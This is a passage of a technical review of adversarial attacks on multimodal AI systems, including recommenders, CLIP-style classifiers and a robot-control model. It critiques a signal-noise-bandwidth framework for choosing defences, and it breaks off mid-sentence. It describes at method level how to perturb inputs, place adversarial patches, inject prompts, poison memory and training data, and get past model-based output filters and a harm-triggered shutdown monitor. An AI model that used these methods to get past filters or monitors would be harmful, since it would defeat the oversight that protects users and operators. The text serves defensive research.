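The users who most influenced the image perturbation were mostly not those who most influenced the text perturbation. Each perturbation therefore favours a different group, and the combination suits neither as well as it could. This conflict arises because one altered product has to appeal to many people, so an attacker with a single victim would not face it in this form.

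Their defence, UAT-MC, is a form of adversarial training. The defender can't know which product an attacker will promote, so the training treats every product as a possible target. For each example, the simulated attacker takes one step that increases

$$L' + \alpha\big[\cos(\Gamma_{v+},\Gamma_{t+}) + \cos(\Gamma_{v-},\Gamma_{t-})\big].$$

Here $L'$ is the ranking loss on perturbed embeddings. It is large when the model ranks a product the user has not interacted with above one they have. The $\Gamma$ terms are the gradients of $L'$ for image and text, with a plus for the product the user interacted with and a minus for the other one. The bracket rewards perturbations for which the image and text gradients point the same way. The defender then updates the model to lower the combined ranking loss on clean and perturbed embeddings.

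Xian and colleagues tested two recommender models, VBPR and MMGCN, on three sets of Amazon products. The table shows how much a PGD attack with aligned gradients increased the share of users who were shown the product.

| Products and model | No defence | Adversarial training without alignment | UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 521% | 294% | 149% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 450% | 9% | 9% |
| Sports, VBPR | 28,610% | 14% | 10% |
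| Sports, MMGCN | 2,353% | 25% | 19% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 3,839% | 898% | 28% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 64,715% | 149% | 122% |

The enormous percentages come from tiny starting values. The largest is a rise from 0.014% of users to 9.1%.

Most of the protection comes from ordinary adversarial training, and alignment makes a large difference only for VBPR on baby products and clothing. Xian and colleagues attribute this difference to alignment producing stronger attacks to train on, but their own attack results offer little support for this. Against undefended models, aligning the gradients raised the gain from 516% to 521% for VBPR on baby products, and by less than 4% of its previous value in every other case. It sometimes added more against adversarially trained models, but never more than about 6% for VBPR on baby products and clothing. The alignment term may mainly act as an extra regulariser,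 or some of the improvement may come from tuning the additional setting $\alpha$. Recommendation quality on clean data fell by 5% to 18% compared with the undefended models, nearly all of it because of adversarial training itself.

A conversational model may behave differently from these recommenders. The attackers also had full access to the system and changed embeddings directly, so the results do not show what someone could achieve by editing a photograph and a product description.

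### Disagreement between modalities as a warning

If an attacker changes only the image, it may no longer match the text, and a defender can check for this. In the rotation example, a detector that flags pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.95 would catch an attacker who rotates one vector by 20 degrees. But an attacker who controls both inputs can rotate both vectors the same way, which keeps their similarity at 1, so the pair passes. Attackers can therefore coordinate their changes to evade a consistency check as well as to break the match between image and text.

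A consistency check also needs inputs that ought to agree. A photograph should usually match its caption, but it may have little in common with a question about it, and jokes often depend on a mismatch, so the check would raise false alarms. It can also miss attacks, because a picture of a written instruction can be an attack without contradicting anything the user typed.

*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP-style classifiers while they are in use. It builds on an earlier defence that adds a corrective perturbation to each incoming image. Under strong attacks, the corrected image could still drift towards the wrong text, and the gap between its two best-matching labels varied widely when the researchers flipped the image or added a little noise. The new method therefore looks for corrections that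 keep the image consistent with the text and across these altered views. The views require no second modality, so the approach can be used when the text provides no independent evidence.

Another option is robust fusion, which combines modalities so that none can determine the answer alone. Suppose three classifiers judge the same event from video, sound and a transcript, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 97% of the time on clean inputs. If an attacker controls the video completely, the vote is still right when both other classifiers are right, which happens 81% of the time. The benefit depends on the modalities carrying redundant information and on each getting enough weight. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that several vision-language models favour text over images, so a clean image may not correct a misleading text. Clean text does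 not reliably protect against a tampered image either, as the inflated scores for papers with altered figures show.

### Models that control robots

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into motor commands, such as how far to move an arm and whether to close its gripper. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, in a simulator. They used four groups of tasks from a collection called LIBERO, which tested spatial relations, object recognition, goals and longer sequences of actions. The robot had five trials per task, each with up to 200 control steps. The table gives average failure rates over the four groups.

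| Attack | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Optimised changes to the instruction (five kinds) | 40–79% |
| Text added before or after the instruction (three kinds) | 41–82% |
| Random noise in the image (six kinds) | 48–85% |
| Patch that resembles an object in the scene | 75% |
| Patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Mismatched image and instruction (four kinds) | 96–100% |

For the patches, Yan and colleagues used gradients to maximise the squared distance between the normal motor command and the one under attack. For the mismatch attack, they maximised the average change in similarity between every image patch $p_i$ and every word $w_j$:

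$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w'_j)\big|,$$

where the primes mark the perturbed versions. This is a coordinated attack, but the results don't show that coordination was necessary, because the patch on the arm already made every trial fail. The mismatch tests also seem to pair tasks from one group with material from another. If so, many failures are unsurprising, since a robot with the wrong instruction can hardly complete the original task.

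The other figures are also hard to interpret because the results table gives no failure rate without an attack. Yan and colleagues mention that the model completed fewer of the non-spatial tasks than the spatial ones even before the attacks. With one kind of noise, the robot failed only 14% of the spatial tasks, so its normal failure rate on them is probably no higher. Several of the altered instructions also meant something different from the originals. When "the one" replaced "the black bowl", the robot picked up the wrong object, as a person might have. The patch results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the model, because the instruction was still correct and the patch covered only part of the image.

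Acting also lets errors build up. A wrong movement changes the next camera image, which the model uses to choose its next movement. If each of 200 steps independently had a 1% chance of an error that ruined the task, the robot would finish only about 13% of the time. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, but a patch on the arm can remain in view and disturb every attempt to recover. But all these attacks only had to make the robot fail. Steering it through a particular harmful sequence of movements would be harder, and Yan and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker could do that.

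## Describing attacks by signal, noise and bandwidth

Attacks can be as different as a patch on a robot's arm, a false caption in a training set and an instruction hidden in a web page, and nobody can design a separate defence for each one. Sun and colleagues sort attacks by signal, noise and bandwidth, three quantities from communication theory. They use the formula that connects these quantities to argue that limiting what a system can do protects it better than making the model more robust.

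### The Shannon-Hartley formula

The formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information reliably:

$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

$C$ is the capacity in bits per second, and $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the range of frequencies that the channel carries. $S$ and $N$ are the average power of the signal and of the noise. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,023 can carry $3{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}024 = 30{,}000$ bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth at the same ratio gives 60,000, but doubling only the signal power gives about 33,000.

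Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, explains the logarithm with a rough count. A signal of bandwidth $B$ has $2B$ independent samples per second. Noise blurs each sample, so the receiver can distinguish only about $\sqrt{(S+N)/N} = \sqrt{1+S/N}$ levels. When $S/N$ is 1,023, the receiver can distinguish 32 levels, or 5 bits per sample, so 6,000 samples per second carry 30,000 bits per second.

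The proof uses geometry instead. A transmission of $T$ seconds is a point in a space of $2TB$ dimensions. Noise moves the point by a distance of about $\sqrt{2TBN}$, so each signal needs a ball of that radius to itself. All the received signals lie in a larger ball of radius $\sqrt{2TB(S+N)}$. The number of distinguishable signals therefore can't exceed the ratio of the volumes,

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{S+N}{N}}\right)^{2TB} = \left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)^{TB}.$$

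Taking the logarithm and dividing by $T$ gives the formula. Shannon also proved that a sufficiently elaborate code can come arbitrarily close to this limit with an arbitrarily low error rate.

The theorem assumes random noise with a Gaussian distribution and equal power at all frequencies. An attacker instead chooses an adversarial perturbation after looking at the input, so power alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, well-chosen changes shifted the score almost 400 times as far as random changes of the same size.

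### What the letters mean for a multimodal system

Sun and colleagues keep the formula but redefine its terms. Capacity is a model's ability to learn and make predictions from its inputs. Signal is the meaningful information the model can extract from an input in any modality. Noise is everything irrelevant or disruptive, including sensor errors, perturbations and the model's own uncertainty. Bandwidth is how much meaningful information a system or agent can pass on, given the limits on communication between its parts.

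None of these quantities has a unit, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a chatbot's capacity. Sun and colleagues call their use of it an "interpretive abstraction". The analogy mainly preserves the direction of each effect, with capacity falling when noise rises or when signal or bandwidth falls. The signal-to-noise ratio describes the model itself, and bandwidth describes the system around it, including its tools, its memory and any other agents it communicates with.

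### Where attacks and defences fall

This table gives the main placements, with a defence for each.

| Attack | Effect on the axes | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image or text | More noise | Clean the input |
| Harmful text inside an image | Less signal | Extract the text and check it |
| Training images with false captions | Less signal | Remove pairs that do not match |
| False captions plus perturbed images | Less signal, more noise | Compare images by their features |
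| Prompt injection | Less bandwidth | Block contaminated data |
| False documents in memory | Less bandwidth | Restrict what the system retrieves |

Perturbations add noise, which a defender can try to remove, for instance by compressing images or running text through a spelling and grammar checker.

Placing a harmful request as text inside an image counts as an attack on signal because the model may recognise the request less readily than if it were typed. The defender can extract the text with character-recognition software and then filter it. Poisoning reduces signal during training by teaching the model a false connection. To detect poisoning, the defender can look for captions that match their images poorly, or for images whose features are unusual for their label.

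Prompt injection is on the bandwidth axis because it exploits an open path between untrusted data and the system's actions. Sun and colleagues put DataSentinel on this axis too, as a control on that path.

Memory poisoning uses a similar path. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents in a database and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker who can plant a document there can influence later answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a document also adds noise, but they consider unrestricted retrieval the main weakness. They don't test a defence against it. One of their proposals for future research is to use cryptographic signatures on incoming information, which would let a system ignore unsigned documents. But a signature only proves where a document came from, and a trusted sender can still pass on something harmful.

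The survey covers 229 papers and assigns 83 to noise, 42 to signal and 104 to bandwidth. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ from what attackers do. Sun and colleagues list only 73 attacks (42 on models and 31 on systems), so many of the papers evidently introduce no attack of their own. They also count the scheme's ability to classify every paper as a strength, but the three categories are so broad that almost any paper could fit.

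### Attacks that fit more than one axis

The counts add up to 229, so each paper appears under only one axis, though some attacks belong under two. Nightshade, a poisoning method, perturbs training images and gives them the wrong captions, and Sun and colleagues mark it as affecting both signal and noise.

Other cases fall into different categories depending on whether one looks at the means or the result. If a perturbed image makes an assistant change the user's calendar, the means is noise, but the harm comes through a tool. Some perturbations make a model write very long answers, which wastes time and electricity without necessarily making the answers wrong. A backdoor trigger adds a false signal, although the survey records it as a loss of signal. Wang and colleagues saw perturbations that started as noise turn into pieces of legible text that the model could read.

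Attacks that extract private information reverse the directions. The attacker tries to filter out noise and increase signal to recover training data or a hidden prompt from the model's answers, so a defender may want more noise. Differential privacy, for example, adds calibrated randomness so that the output reveals little about any one training example. Sun and colleagues consider differential privacy impractical for multimodal models at present and found no comprehensive defence against extraction.

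Defenders often benefit more from asking which step of an attack they could interrupt than from placing the attack on the axes of signal, noise and bandwidth. The attack on the calendar fails if compression destroys the perturbation, or if the assistant has no access to the calendar while it handles a stranger's picture. If a defender records only one of the attack's two positions on the axes instead of its full description, the record won't show that both defences are available.

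### Two meanings of bandwidth

Sun and colleagues' tables show attacks lowering bandwidth and defences raising it, but in their theorem defences protect the system by lowering it. They also write that an output filter "constrains effective bandwidth", yet mark it with an upward arrow.

The contradiction disappears if there are two bandwidths. One measures the system's capacity for authorised work, which attacks reduce and defences restore. The other measures the attacker's opportunities to cause unauthorised behaviour, which defences should reduce. With separate symbols, the two capacities are

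$$C_{\text{use}} = B_{\text{use}} \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right), \qquad C_{\text{harm}} = B_{\text{harm}} \log_2(1+\gamma).$$

Sun and colleagues call $\gamma$ the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as an attack gets stronger. They also write it as $S/N$, so the meaning of $S/N$, too, differs between $C_{\text{use}}$ and $C_{\text{harm}}$. A perturbation lowers the ratio in $C_{\text{use}}$ and raises the one in $C_{\text{harm}}$.

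The same measure often affects both bandwidths. If a company removes an assistant's ability to make payments, an attacker can no longer use it to steal money, but the customer can't use it to pay a bill either. A defender who looks only at $C_{\text{harm}}$ would therefore switch off everything. The detection game avoids this by penalizing false alarms, but the theorem has no such term.

### The asymmetry theorem

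Sun and colleagues define harm capacity as the maximum rate at which someone can force a system into unauthorised behaviour. They state as a theorem that restricting bandwidth is strictly better than reducing $\gamma$ against an unbounded attacker ($\gamma \to \infty$).

Dropping the subscript, write $C = B\log_2(1+\gamma) = B\ln(1+\gamma)/\ln 2$. The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{B}{\ln 2\,(1+\gamma)}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial B} = \log_2(1+\gamma).$$

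As $\gamma$ grows, the derivative of $C$ with respect to $\gamma$ falls to zero, while its derivative with respect to $B$ keeps rising. Sun and colleagues conclude that as attacks get stronger, improving defences inside the model helps less and limiting the system helps more. They add that for any finite $\gamma$, $C$ goes to zero as $B$ does.

A numerical example with $B = 4$ compares two defences, one that halves the bandwidth and one that cuts the ratio to a tenth.

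| | $\gamma = 1{,}023$ | $\gamma = 80$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm capacity with no extra defence | 40 | 25.4 | 4 |
| Half the bandwidth | 20 | 12.7 | 2 |
| A tenth of the ratio | 26.8 | 12.7 | 0.55 |

Against the strong attack, halving the bandwidth works better. Against the weak one, cutting the ratio does. They tie when

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\gamma) = \log_2\!\left(1+\tfrac{\gamma}{10}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad 1+\gamma = \left(1+\tfrac{\gamma}{10}\right)^2,$$

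which gives $\gamma = 80$. The value of $B$ cancels out, so the tie is at 80 for any bandwidth.

### Comparing cuts of different sizes

The derivatives in the proof are in different units, so comparing their sizes doesn't show that limiting bandwidth is more effective. At $B = 4$ and $\gamma = 1{,}023$, they are 10 per unit of bandwidth and about 0.0056 per unit of the ratio, but one unit is a quarter of the bandwidth and only about a thousandth of the ratio. Measuring bandwidth in different units would change the comparison without changing the system.

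Proportional cuts are easier to compare. Reducing $B$ by 1% always lowers harm capacity by 1%. Reducing $\gamma$ by 1% lowers it by about

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1+\gamma)\ln(1+\gamma)} \text{ per cent},$$

or 0.14% at $\gamma = 1{,}023$ and 0.72% at $\gamma = 1$. This is always less than 1%, and the same holds for larger cuts. Dividing $B$ by some factor lowers capacity more than dividing $\gamma$ by the same factor, however strong or weak the attack is. On this comparison the theorem's conclusion is right, and it doesn't even need an unbounded attacker.

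But a defender rarely has to choose between cutting the ratio and cutting the bandwidth by the same factor. If a defence can cut the ratio to a hundredth, harm capacity at $\gamma = 1{,}023$ falls to 14.0, lower than the 20 from halving the bandwidth. Dividing $\gamma$ by $k$ reduces capacity as much as halving $B$ does when $\gamma = k(k-2)$, which is 80 for a tenfold cut and 9,800 for a hundredfold cut. The formula doesn't account for how either defence affects the assistant's speed or usefulness. Compressing an image takes almost no time, while removing half of an assistant's functions might make it useless.

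The claim of vanishing returns also assumes that each cut subtracts a fixed amount from the ratio. Subtracting one from a ratio of a million barely reduces capacity, but a tenfold cut in any large ratio reduces it by about $B\log_2 10 \approx 3.3B$. With $B = 4$, the reduction is 13.2 at $\gamma = 1{,}023$ and 13.3 at a million. Returns therefore shrink only relative to total capacity, which is about 40 at the first ratio and 80 at the second.

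### An unbounded attacker and the order of moves

In this formula, limiting bandwidth caps harm only if the limit is zero. For any $B$ above zero, $B\log_2(1+\gamma)$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ does. If a defender halves the bandwidth from 4 to 2, an attacker can restore the original capacity of 40 by raising the signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$ from 1,023 to 1,048,575. That increase may be difficult, but it is possible under the formula if the attacker is unbounded.

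The proof reaches its reassuring limit by fixing the strength of the attack and then letting bandwidth shrink. This amounts to letting the defender move last. In symbols,

$$\sup_{\gamma}\,\inf_{B>0}\; B\log_2(1+\gamma) = 0, \qquad \inf_{B>0}\,\sup_{\gamma}\; B\log_2(1+\gamma) = \infty.$$

On the left, the defender responds to a known attack and can make the harm as small as they like. On the right, the defender commits first, as a company deploying a system usually must, and the worst-case harm is unlimited. When $B$ is above zero, the defender can therefore guarantee a limit on harm only if the attacker is bounded. For example, the bound $\gamma \le \Gamma$ gives a maximum harm of $B\log_2(1+\Gamma)$.

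Real limits can do better than the formula suggests. Suppose an assistant can send at most $B$ e-mails an hour, and an attacker can make a share $q$ of them harmful. The number of harmful e-mails per hour is

$$B q \le B.$$

With a limit of four messages, an attack can produce at most four, because $q$ can't exceed 1. Halving $B$ now has the same effect as halving $q$. The advantage of $B$ is that the designer sets it directly, whereas $q$ depends partly on the attacker. But a single e-mail can still contain an entire customer database, so limiting the number of messages doesn't limit the damage each one does.

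### Filters that an attacker can fool

The theorem also treats $B$ and $\gamma$ as independent, but they are linked even in an ordinary radio channel, because a wider band usually lets in more noise. Shannon writes the noise power as $N_0 B$, where $N_0$ is the noise per hertz, and shows that capacity then levels off as bandwidth grows. For a fixed signal power, halving the band doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, so the capacity in the example would fall from 40 to 22, not 20.

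In an AI system the link is stronger, because many of the defences on the bandwidth axis are themselves models. The output filter that Sun and colleagues tested is a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to judge whether an answer is safe. DataSentinel relies on a language model too. An attacker who improves the attack may therefore fool the filter as well as the model behind it. If bandwidth depends on the strength of the attack, the derivative gains a term:

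$$\frac{dC}{d\gamma} = \frac{B(\gamma)}{\ln 2\,(1+\gamma)} + B'(\gamma)\log_2(1+\gamma).$$

The proof leaves out the term with $B'(\gamma)$, the rate at which the filter lets more through as the attack improves. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful outputs, which reduces the bandwidth from 4 to 0.04 and the harm capacity at $\gamma = 1{,}023$ from 40 to 0.4. If the attacker then finds a wording that the filter misses half the time, capacity rises to 20, even though the model hasn't changed.

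Experiments with image classifiers suggest that this concern is realistic. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports attacks built on many substitute models and tested against six defended classifiers. Strengthening the attack with more substitutes raised the success rate by more than 30% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a generative network, and by more than 70% against a denoiser guided by a classifier's features. The evidence is indirect because these defences clean inputs instead of blocking outputs, but they also depend on a neural network.

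By contrast, a more persuasive prompt can't get around some fixed rules. For example, it won't create a function for sending e-mail if the assistant's software doesn't have one. The theorem fits controls like this much better than it fits a second model, though both appear on the same axis.

### Does the evidence support a logarithm?

Sun and colleagues defend the logarithm by citing a result on how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of data that form round clouds on opposite sides of the origin in $d$ dimensions. In the case they analysed, one example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. For a classifier that also withstands changes of up to $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, the necessary number $n$ satisfies

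$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d} \;\le\; c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With too few examples, any learning method does little better than guessing under attack.

This is an obstacle for defences inside the model. For an image with 150,528 numbers, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so robust learning could take hundreds of times as many examples as standard learning. The researchers saw a similar difficulty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images.

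But in this result, the number of examples grows with the square root of the dimension $d$ and the square of $\epsilon$, not with the logarithm of the attack's strength. The only logarithm is of $d$, in the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Within the range the theorem covers, quadrupling the number of examples roughly doubles the perturbation that a classifier can withstand, so returns diminish following a power law.

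Schmidt and colleagues also describe a case in which robust learning needs no extra training examples. If every coordinate is −1 or 1, as in a black-and-white image, and the attacker can change each by less than 1, rounding back to −1 or 1 restores the original exactly. One training example is then enough for robust learning, as it is for standard learning, provided the classifier includes this rounding step. Rounding also greatly reduced the number of training examples needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white. A defence on the noise axis can therefore remove an attack completely if the data and the attacker's budget allow it.

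The other support that Sun and colleagues cite is the scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power. These are power laws as well. Measurements of attacks and defences have produced several different curves, none of which matches the formula:

- *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the power law that Hughes and colleagues found for repeated jailbreak attempts. Under that law the success rate approaches 1, whereas harm capacity has no upper limit.
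- In the relation that Howe and colleagues fitted, the odds of success grow as a power of the attacker's computing power.
- Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on adversarially trained text classifiers. The computing power needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

Canale's exponent means that a model ten times as large needs about four times as much defensive computing power. This grows more slowly than the computing power needed to train the model, so adversarial training doesn't necessarily become impractical for larger models. The data cover one way of training one family of classifiers against an attack of fixed strength, so they don't show what happens when attackers also use more computing power.

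### Actions a system cannot take

The strongest part of the argument, which doesn't depend on any formula, is that no attack can make a system take an action it is unable to take. An assistant without access to a bank account can't transfer money, and a model that accepts only text can't be attacked with perturbed images. In the formula, this is the case $B = 0$, where harm capacity is zero for every finite $\gamma$.

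This works best when the harmful action is separate from the useful ones. A chatbot's harmful and harmless answers leave through the same channel, so the developer can't close it without ending the service. A person or program has to judge each answer, and an attacker may fool that judge. The scores that a model gives to scientific papers present the same problem. A robot is an intermediate case, because its motors have to move, but a mechanical limit on speed or force can rule out some injuries whatever the model commands.

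A developer can also close a channel for some inputs and leave it open for others. Sun and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, a method from software security that divides a system into units with few privileges and narrow, controlled connections. One unit might read e-mails from strangers while another handles refunds. If the reading unit can pass on only one of eight labels, such as "complaint" or "delivery question", it transmits at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per e-mail. Information theory applies exactly here, since Shannon measures the information in a choice among $M$ possibilities as $\log_2 M$ bits.

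An attacker who takes over the reading unit still can't send instructions to the refund unit, but they can choose the wrong label. If one of the labels triggers an automatic refund, three bits are enough to steal money. The refund unit therefore needs its own limits, such as a maximum refund. Compartmentalisation also makes the system less useful, because the refund unit no longer sees the details of the complaint.

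Narrow connections matter even more when many agents exchange messages. Sun and colleagues point out that one compromised agent can infect others in a chain. If each infected agent infects two more, the tenth round brings 1,024 new infections. If limits on communication reduce the average to 0.8, the outbreak dies out after infecting about $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ agents, including the first. In this case, a moderate reduction in bandwidth can stop the spread without closing the channel.

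Developers can separate the units with containers or virtual machines, which keep programs apart on the same computer. These barriers are software and can have flaws, so saying that a unit "cannot" do something is correct only if the rest of the system enforces that limit, which a designer still has to check. Sun and colleagues suggest proving such limits mathematically where possible.

### Automatic shutdown

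As a last resort, Sun and colleagues propose a system that shuts itself down when the estimated harm gets too high. This sets $B$ to zero for everything at once. Let $H(s)$ be the estimated harm when the system is in state $s$, $h_{\text{crit}}$ the highest acceptable level, and $u_{\text{sd}}$ the action of shutting down. The rule is

$$\pi_{\text{sd}}(s) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{sd}} & \text{if } H(s) \ge h_{\text{crit}}, \\ \text{the regular action} & \text{if } H(s) < h_{\text{crit}}. \end{cases}$$

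Once the system has shut down, nothing can restart it. A compromised unit might erase its internal state or cut its connections, and in more serious cases the whole system or its hardware would stop. Sun and colleagues compare this to SEAM, a training method that makes a model collapse if someone tries to retrain it for harmful purposes.

They suggest estimating $H$ as the share of malicious responses among the last $K$ high-risk requests. They base the threshold on how often attacks still succeed against the best known defences, so that familiar attacks don't trigger a shutdown. Known attacks can still trigger one by chance. Suppose they succeed 2% of the time, $K$ is 100 and the threshold is 5%. If all 100 requests are known attacks, the chance that five or more succeed and shut the system down is 5%. Over 20 separate groups of 100 such requests, the chance of at least one shutdown is about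 65%.

Raising the threshold to 10% reduces the chance to about 1 in 30,000 per group, but a new attack could then produce nine malicious responses among the last 100 without triggering anything. A rule based on a count of past harm can't prevent the first harmful response, which may be the one that matters. The monitor also has to recognise malicious responses. If it misses half of them, the true rate can reach 20% before the estimate reaches 10%. If it can recognise them immediately, it could block each one, so counting is more useful when recognition comes later, for example from human reviewers.

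An attacker may also trigger the shutdown on purpose, perhaps with no interest in the content of the responses. If the threshold is ten malicious responses in 100, someone with a new attack that works half the time needs only about 20 attempts to shut down the service for every user. Sun and colleagues accept a loss of availability to limit harm, but their test of whether shutdown is worthwhile compares only worst-case harm with and without it, so a system that shut down immediately would do very well.

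A better rule would account for the loss caused by the outage. If continuing carries a probability $p$ of harm $L$, and shutting down causes a loss $c$, shutdown is worthwhile on average when $pL > c$. If $L$ is a hundred times as large as $c$, the threshold is a probability of 1%. In a hospital, where an outage could injure patients, $c$ may be almost as large as $L$, and the threshold should be much higher.

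Compartmentalisation lowers $c$ because the operator can stop one unit and keep the rest running. If the operator stops the payment unit, customers can still ask about deliveries. Pausing a unit temporarily lowers $c$ further and preserves the records investigators need, whereas erasing its internal state could destroy evidence of how the attacker got in.

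## When a few axes are enough to choose a defence

Sorting attacks by signal, noise and bandwidth saves a defender work only if attacks on the same axis respond similarly to defences. Sun and colleagues claim that the axes form a "structural prior that collapses the defense search space", but they don't state when it is safe to narrow the search this way.

The survey lists 73 attacks and 15 defences, so testing every defence against every attack takes 15 × 73 = 1,095 trials. If one attack can represent each of the three axes, 15 × 3 = 45 trials are enough. The difference matters because a proper trial needs an adaptive attack, which takes far more computing power than replaying a stored one. The difference grows if the defender also considers running two defences together. The 15 defences form 105 pairs, so testing single defences and pairs takes 120 × 73 = 8,760 trials, or 120 × 3 = 360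 with three representative attacks.

This shortens only the list of attacks. A defender could also save trials by testing each defence only against attacks on its own axis, but that is riskier because a defence can stop attacks on other axes too. For example, a filter on a model's answers counts as a bandwidth control, but it can stop a jailbreak that works through a perturbed image.

### When one attack can stand for many

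Divide the attacks into classes and pick a representative from each. Let $P(d,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and suppose that any two attacks $a$ and $a'$ in the same class satisfy

$$|P(d,a) - P(d,a')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every defence } d.$$

Then the minimax value calculated from the representatives alone, $V_R$, is within $\epsilon$ of the true value $V$.

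To prove this, fix a defence $d$. The representatives are themselves attacks, so the worst of them can't do more damage than the worst attack overall. Now let $a^*$ be the most successful attack on $d$, and $r^*$ the representative of its class. By assumption, $P(d,a^*) \le P(d,r^*) + \epsilon$. Together these give

$$\max_{r} P(d,r) \;\le\; \max_a P(d,a) \;\le\; \max_{r} P(d,r) + \epsilon,$$

where $r$ runs over the representatives. The inequalities hold for every defence, so they still hold after taking the minimum over $d$ in each part:

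$$V_R \le V \le V_R + \epsilon.$$

The defence that does best against the representatives, $d_R$, has a true worst case of at most $V_R + \epsilon$, which is at most $V + \epsilon$. Choosing by representatives therefore raises the defender's worst case by at most $\epsilon$. The same holds for random mixtures of defences, because an average of differences that are each at most $\epsilon$ is also at most $\epsilon$.

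Checking the condition in full would take all 1,095 trials, but 115 are enough for a useful check. The defender picks $d_R$ using the 45 trials, then tests only that defence against the other 70 attacks. If $W$ is its worst result across all the attacks, then $V_R \le V \le W$, so $d_R$ is at most $W - V_R$ worse than the best defence available. If this gap is too large, the defender can add the attack that produced $W$ as a fourth representative, run it against the other 14 defences, and choose again.

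### When the representative is misleading

The invented numbers below show success rates for three attacks that all add noise to an image.

| | Representative | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the image | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Harden the encoder | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The hardened encoder is the better defence, with a true worst case of 0.25 compared with 0.70 for compression, which the third attack survives. But the tester would choose compression, because the representative attack scores 0.05 against it and 0.20 against the hardened encoder. The theorem still holds, but $\epsilon$ is 0.65, so it only places the value between 0.05 and 0.70. If the tester had used the third attack as the representative, they would have chosen the hardened encoder, because that attack is the strongest against both defences.

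Sun and colleagues' tests show a gap of this kind. They looked for poisoned training images by comparing visual features, which caught 100% of the images altered by Nightshade but only 26% of those from Object-Backdoor. Their scheme classes both attacks as lowering the signal. If the payoff is the share of poisoned images that the detector misses, $\epsilon$ for this class is at least 0.74.

A tester who picks an attack at random will often miss the exception. An adaptive attacker looks for it, because they gain nothing from using a typical method. They can also create a new exception, such as a perturbation computed to survive compression. The $\epsilon$ measured on published attacks is therefore a lower limit on the $\epsilon$ for a deployed defence.

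### How many defences a random mixture needs

Another way to justify a few axes is to look at the whole table of payoffs. The table has rank $r$ if $r$ is the smallest number of products that can reproduce every entry:

$$P(d,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_k(d)\, g_k(a).$$

With three axes, the payoff matrix would have a rank of at most 3 if three numbers described each defence (its remaining weakness to noise, signal and bandwidth attacks) and three weights described each attack.

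Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that with a payoff table of rank $r$, an optimal random strategy needs at most $r+1$ of the available choices. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2007), in *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games*, gave a short proof based on convexity. For a defender it goes as follows:

1. Treat each defence's row of success rates as a point, with one coordinate per attack. Because the table has rank $r$, all these points lie in a space of $r$ dimensions.
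2. A random mixture of defences corresponds to a weighted average of the points.
3. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in $r$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $r+1$ of them.

The defender can therefore replace an optimal mixture of 15 defences with a mixture of at most $r+1$ without changing how often any attack succeeds. With rank 3, four defences are enough, however many attacks there are. Stein and colleagues add that the bound falls to $r$ if the smallest flat surface containing all the points does not contain the origin.

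Here is a small case with two axes and four invented defences.

| Defence | Success of a pure noise attack | Success of a pure signal attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose an attack with weight $w$ on noise and $1-w$ on signal succeeds at the weighted average of the two rates. The table then has rank 2, even if it lists thousands of attacks. Choosing among all four defences with equal probability gives attack success rates of 0.45 for noise and 0.55 for signal. Choosing between A and C by a coin toss gives the same two rates, so every attack succeeds as often as before.

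The best mixture uses B three quarters of the time and C one quarter. Attacks then succeed at a rate of 0.425 on both axes, and so does every other attack. With B alone, the worst-case rate would be 0.5. No mixture can guarantee a rate below 0.425, because an attack with $w = 3/8$ succeeds at least that often against each of the four defences. The best mixture uses only two defences, one fewer than the general bound allows.

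Low rank also saves trials. If the rank is exactly 3, the defender can test three attacks on all 15 defences and three defences on all 73 attacks, which takes 45 + 219 − 9 = 255 trials. Let $R$ be the three attacks and $D$ the three defences. As long as the 3 × 3 block $P(D,R)$ is invertible, the remaining entries follow from

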